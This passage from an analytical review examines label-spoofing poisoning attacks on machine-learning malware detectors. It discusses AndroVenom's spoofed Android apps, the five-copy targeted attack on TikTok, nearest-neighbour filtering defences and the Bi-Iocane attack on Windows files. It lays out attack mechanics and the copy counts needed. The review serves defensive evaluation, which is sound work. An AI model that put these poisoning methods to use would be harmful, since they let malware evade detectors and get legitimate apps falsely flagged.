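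The results for 1% spoofing are much less clear. The tree models' losses of 1.3 to 3.6 points are smaller than the variation between splits. The test set had only about 4,100 harmless apps, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about four false alarms, and a few unusual apps can shift the threshold considerably. In the experiments on targeted attacks, the same boosted trees detected 88.2% of malware without any poison, three points more than in this table. That difference between two clean baselines is more than twice the loss attributed to 1% spoofing for the boosted trees.

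Lan and colleagues nevertheless warn in the abstract that 1% spoofing causes "Denial of Service", and in the introduction they put the loss at 15%. No result in the tables matches that figure. The largest loss at 1% on the large dataset was 11.6 points, for the neural network. They also report that most increases in spoofing caused a statistically significant drop on a smaller set of 1,000 apps. This is hard to reconcile with their published figures, in which 1% spoofing lowered the boosted trees' detection rate from 77.7% to 72.6%, a drop smaller than either standard deviation (14.9 and 10.5).

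The damage is easier to see at a fixed detection rate than at a fixed false positive rate. With the threshold set to catch 95% of malware, the boosted trees wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless apps without spoofing, 0.7% with 1% spoofed and 3.0% with 20% spoofed. At a 90% detection rate, 20% spoofing raised the false positive rate from 1.9% to 2.9% for the MaMaDroid forest and from 1.2% to 2.6% for the MalScan forest.

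Lan and colleagues attribute the boosted trees' robustness to each tree correcting the errors of those before it. That explanation is doubtful, because correcting errors also pushes later trees to fit false labels. The boosted trees resisted spoofing better than the two other models that used Drebin's features, but the results do not show whether boosted trees resist it better than forests, because the forests used different features.

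### Five copies of one app

The targeted attack needs far fewer files. The attacker makes several slightly different copies of one harmless app and adds a marker that causes antivirus engines to label them malicious. A detector trained on these copies learns that apps with nearly the same features are malware, so it flags the original. StingRay also placed poison close to its target, but it started from examples that already had the desired label, whereas label spoofing lets the attacker start from the target itself.

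To make the copies differ, the attacker can add API calls that never run but that a feature extractor still counts. Lan and colleagues, whose target was TikTok, simulated this by changing the features directly. Each copy had one extra Drebin feature, or one MaMaDroid or MalScan value raised by 0.1.

Five copies, about 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make all three tree models flag TikTok in every split at a false positive rate of 1%. At the stricter rate of 0.1%, the models differed. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

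| Copies added | Boosted trees, Drebin | Random forest, MaMaDroid | Random forest, MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 90 | – | – |
| 500 | 100 | – | – |

The dashes mark numbers of copies that Lan and colleagues did not test on the forests.

The forests' weakness is consistent with how they learn. A fully grown tree can give five nearly identical apps their own small leaf, and the original will usually land in it. With the usual random sampling, fewer than 1% of the trees will miss all five copies, so voting cannot remove the error. Boosted trees build a score in many small steps, so a few examples may move the target past a lenient threshold but not a strict one. The difference in features could also explain part of the gap.

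With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies, although five were enough at 1%. Its detection rate at the strict setting was only about 60%, which suggests that the threshold was so high that many apps the model scored as suspicious still passed. The neural network was less predictable. At the strict setting, the attack's success rate ranged from 20% to 60% and did not rise steadily as copies were added.

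The targeted attack hardly affected the models' general performance. At a false positive rate of 1%, the boosted trees detected between 96.4% and 96.6% of malware however many copies the attacker added. The availability attack needed 6,575 spoofed apps to lower the same model's detection rate by about five percentage points at that false positive rate, while five were enough for the targeted attack to get TikTok classified as malware.

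In a single study, the same tree models therefore seem robust to scattered false labels but vulnerable to false labels clustered around one app.

### Filtering by nearest neighbours

Lan and colleagues tested a defence that Peri, Gupta and colleagues proposed in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). Like the label correction used against Timber, it compares each training example's label with those of its k nearest neighbours. If the example's label differs from the most common one among its neighbours, the defender removes the example instead of relabelling it. Peri and colleagues designed the filter for images that an attacker had altered to resemble another class, and measured similarity by the internal features of a neural network. In one of their tests, it removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones.

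The filter needs a large enough k. If an attacker adds n similar examples with the same false label, each has n − 1 of the others nearby. Peri and colleagues therefore advised setting k above 2n, so that correctly labelled neighbours can outvote the poisoned ones, and warned that a small, tight cluster could otherwise pass the filter.

Lan and colleagues used 100 copies of TikTok with k set to 3 and 11. A copy's 11 nearest neighbours were probably all other copies with the same false label. By the rule, k should have been more than 200, but they tried values only up to 15 and chose 3 and 11 because the attack succeeded least often at those values.

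The next table shows how the filter affects malware detection without poison and the attack's success with 100 copies. All values are percentages.

| Model | False positive rate | Clean detection, no filter | Clean detection, k = 3 | Clean detection, k = 11 | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, k = 3 | Attack success, k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 0.1 | 88.2 | 85.3 | 72.6 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
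| Boosted trees, Drebin | 1 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 93.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 0.1 | 58.9 | 35.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 1 | 85.4 | 81.1 | 70.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random forest, MalScan | 0.1 | 66.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest, MalScan | 1 | 88.6 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter did not stop the attack on any tree model. The detection rates suggest that the attack failed at 0.1% because the threshold had become so high that almost nothing exceeded it, including TikTok. With k = 11, the forests caught only 12% to 14% of malware even without poison. The filter probably had not removed the poison from the training set, since the attack still succeeded every time at 1%.

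The filter probably reduces performance on clean data because of the apps it removes. A harmless app that resembles malware will have malicious neighbours, so the filter will discard it, but the detector needs such examples to avoid false alarms. Without them, similar apps in the test set get high scores, and the threshold has to be raised. The filter also failed to help the boosted trees against the availability attack. With 10% of the training set spoofed and k = 11, it lowered their detection rate at the strict setting by about a further 20%.

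This experiment doesn't show how the filter would perform against the smallest version of the attack, which uses five copies. Five copies would satisfy the rule with k = 11, because each copy would have only four others among its 11 neighbours. The filter might then remove all five if most of the other neighbours were harmless, but it would still reduce malware detection by the same amount. Raising k above 200 to catch 100 copies would probably reduce detection further.

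### From the simulation to a real detector

All the targeted results concern one app, TikTok. Ten successes in ten splits are compatible with a true success rate of about 75% for that app. Lan and colleagues did not test how success varies between apps. An app whose features lie far from those of other harmless apps may be easy to isolate, while one that resembles many others has correctly labelled neighbours that protect it.

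The researchers also never built the app copies used in the targeted training experiments and only simulated them. The VirusTotal test showed that real apps with a marker receive malicious labels, but those apps did not have the extra API calls. Some of the simulated changes could not occur exactly as described, because MaMaDroid's features are probabilities, and the probabilities of all the calls that can follow a given kind of call must add up to 1. Raising one by 0.1 would lower others, so a real copy would probably differ from the original in more ways than a simulated one.

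In the availability experiments, Lan and colleagues changed the labels of harmless apps already in the training set. A real attacker would add spoofed copies instead, and the originals might remain in the set with their correct labels. Each copy would then have the same features as an original with the opposite label, which should reduce the damage. Anyone who looked for such pairs would also discover the attack, and Lan and colleagues suggest this check for future work.

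The attack also depends on how a company selects its malware. The malware collection in these experiments contains between 100 and 114 apps from each of 196 families. VirusTotal's results assigned every spoofed app to the family of its marker, and the ten markers came from only nine families. If a company capped each family at 114 apps, its collection could include about 1,000 spoofed apps, or 2.5% of the total. An attacker would need markers from dozens more families to reach 20%. Five copies of one app would easily fit under the cap, if the company happened to select them.

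Digital signatures offer a simple defence for well-known apps. A company can keep an allow-list of trusted signatures and never flag an app that carries one, whatever the classifier predicts. An attacker who alters an app cannot sign it with the developer's key, but the original keeps its valid signature. TikTok would be an obvious candidate for such a list, so the demonstration may have used one of the easiest apps to protect. Small developers whose signatures are not listed are more exposed. The final version of the paper describes allow-lists as a partial remedy because they cover only some legitimate apps.

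### Spoofing Windows files in both directions

Yang and colleagues criticised AndroVenom for depending on a known blind spot, which is that detectors don't read the app's resources. If a detector began to read them, the marker would change the app's features as well as its label. Their own attack, Bi-Iocane, alters small parts of a Windows file to which antivirus engines react strongly. Most detectors read these parts, but the changes are too small to affect the file's features much. The attack can also remove patterns that engines react to from malware, so that they label it harmless.

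Yang and colleagues modified real files for 60 targets, half malicious and half harmless, and trained eight types of detector on the results, using labels from 13 antivirus engines run locally. With 100 altered files per target, the detectors misclassified an average of 92% of the original targets, compared with 56% with five. One detector, which used EMBER-style features, misclassified 93% with 100 files and 77% with five. The paper doesn't specify whether that detector was a tree model, so AndroVenom remains the clearer evidence about trees.

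Their results support the part of Lan and colleagues' argument that rested on a single app, since the attack worked on many targets with real files. On VirusTotal, altering 30 harmless files raised the average number of engines that flagged them from 0 to 25.9. Altering 30 malicious files lowered their average from 52.4 to 29.4, but that is still far too many detections for a harmless label under the usual rules. This method therefore remains unproven as a way to get malware into the harmless class of a real training set.

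Six defences reduced the average success rate only to between 82% and 87% when the labels came from all 13 engines. One of them, Levine and Feizi's method of splitting the training set, used only five parts, and 100 files distributed by hash would almost certainly reach all five. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from, limiting the number of similar files, and running or inspecting files whose labels are close to the threshold. Limiting similar files would directly affect both attacks, because each needs several close copies of its target in the training set.
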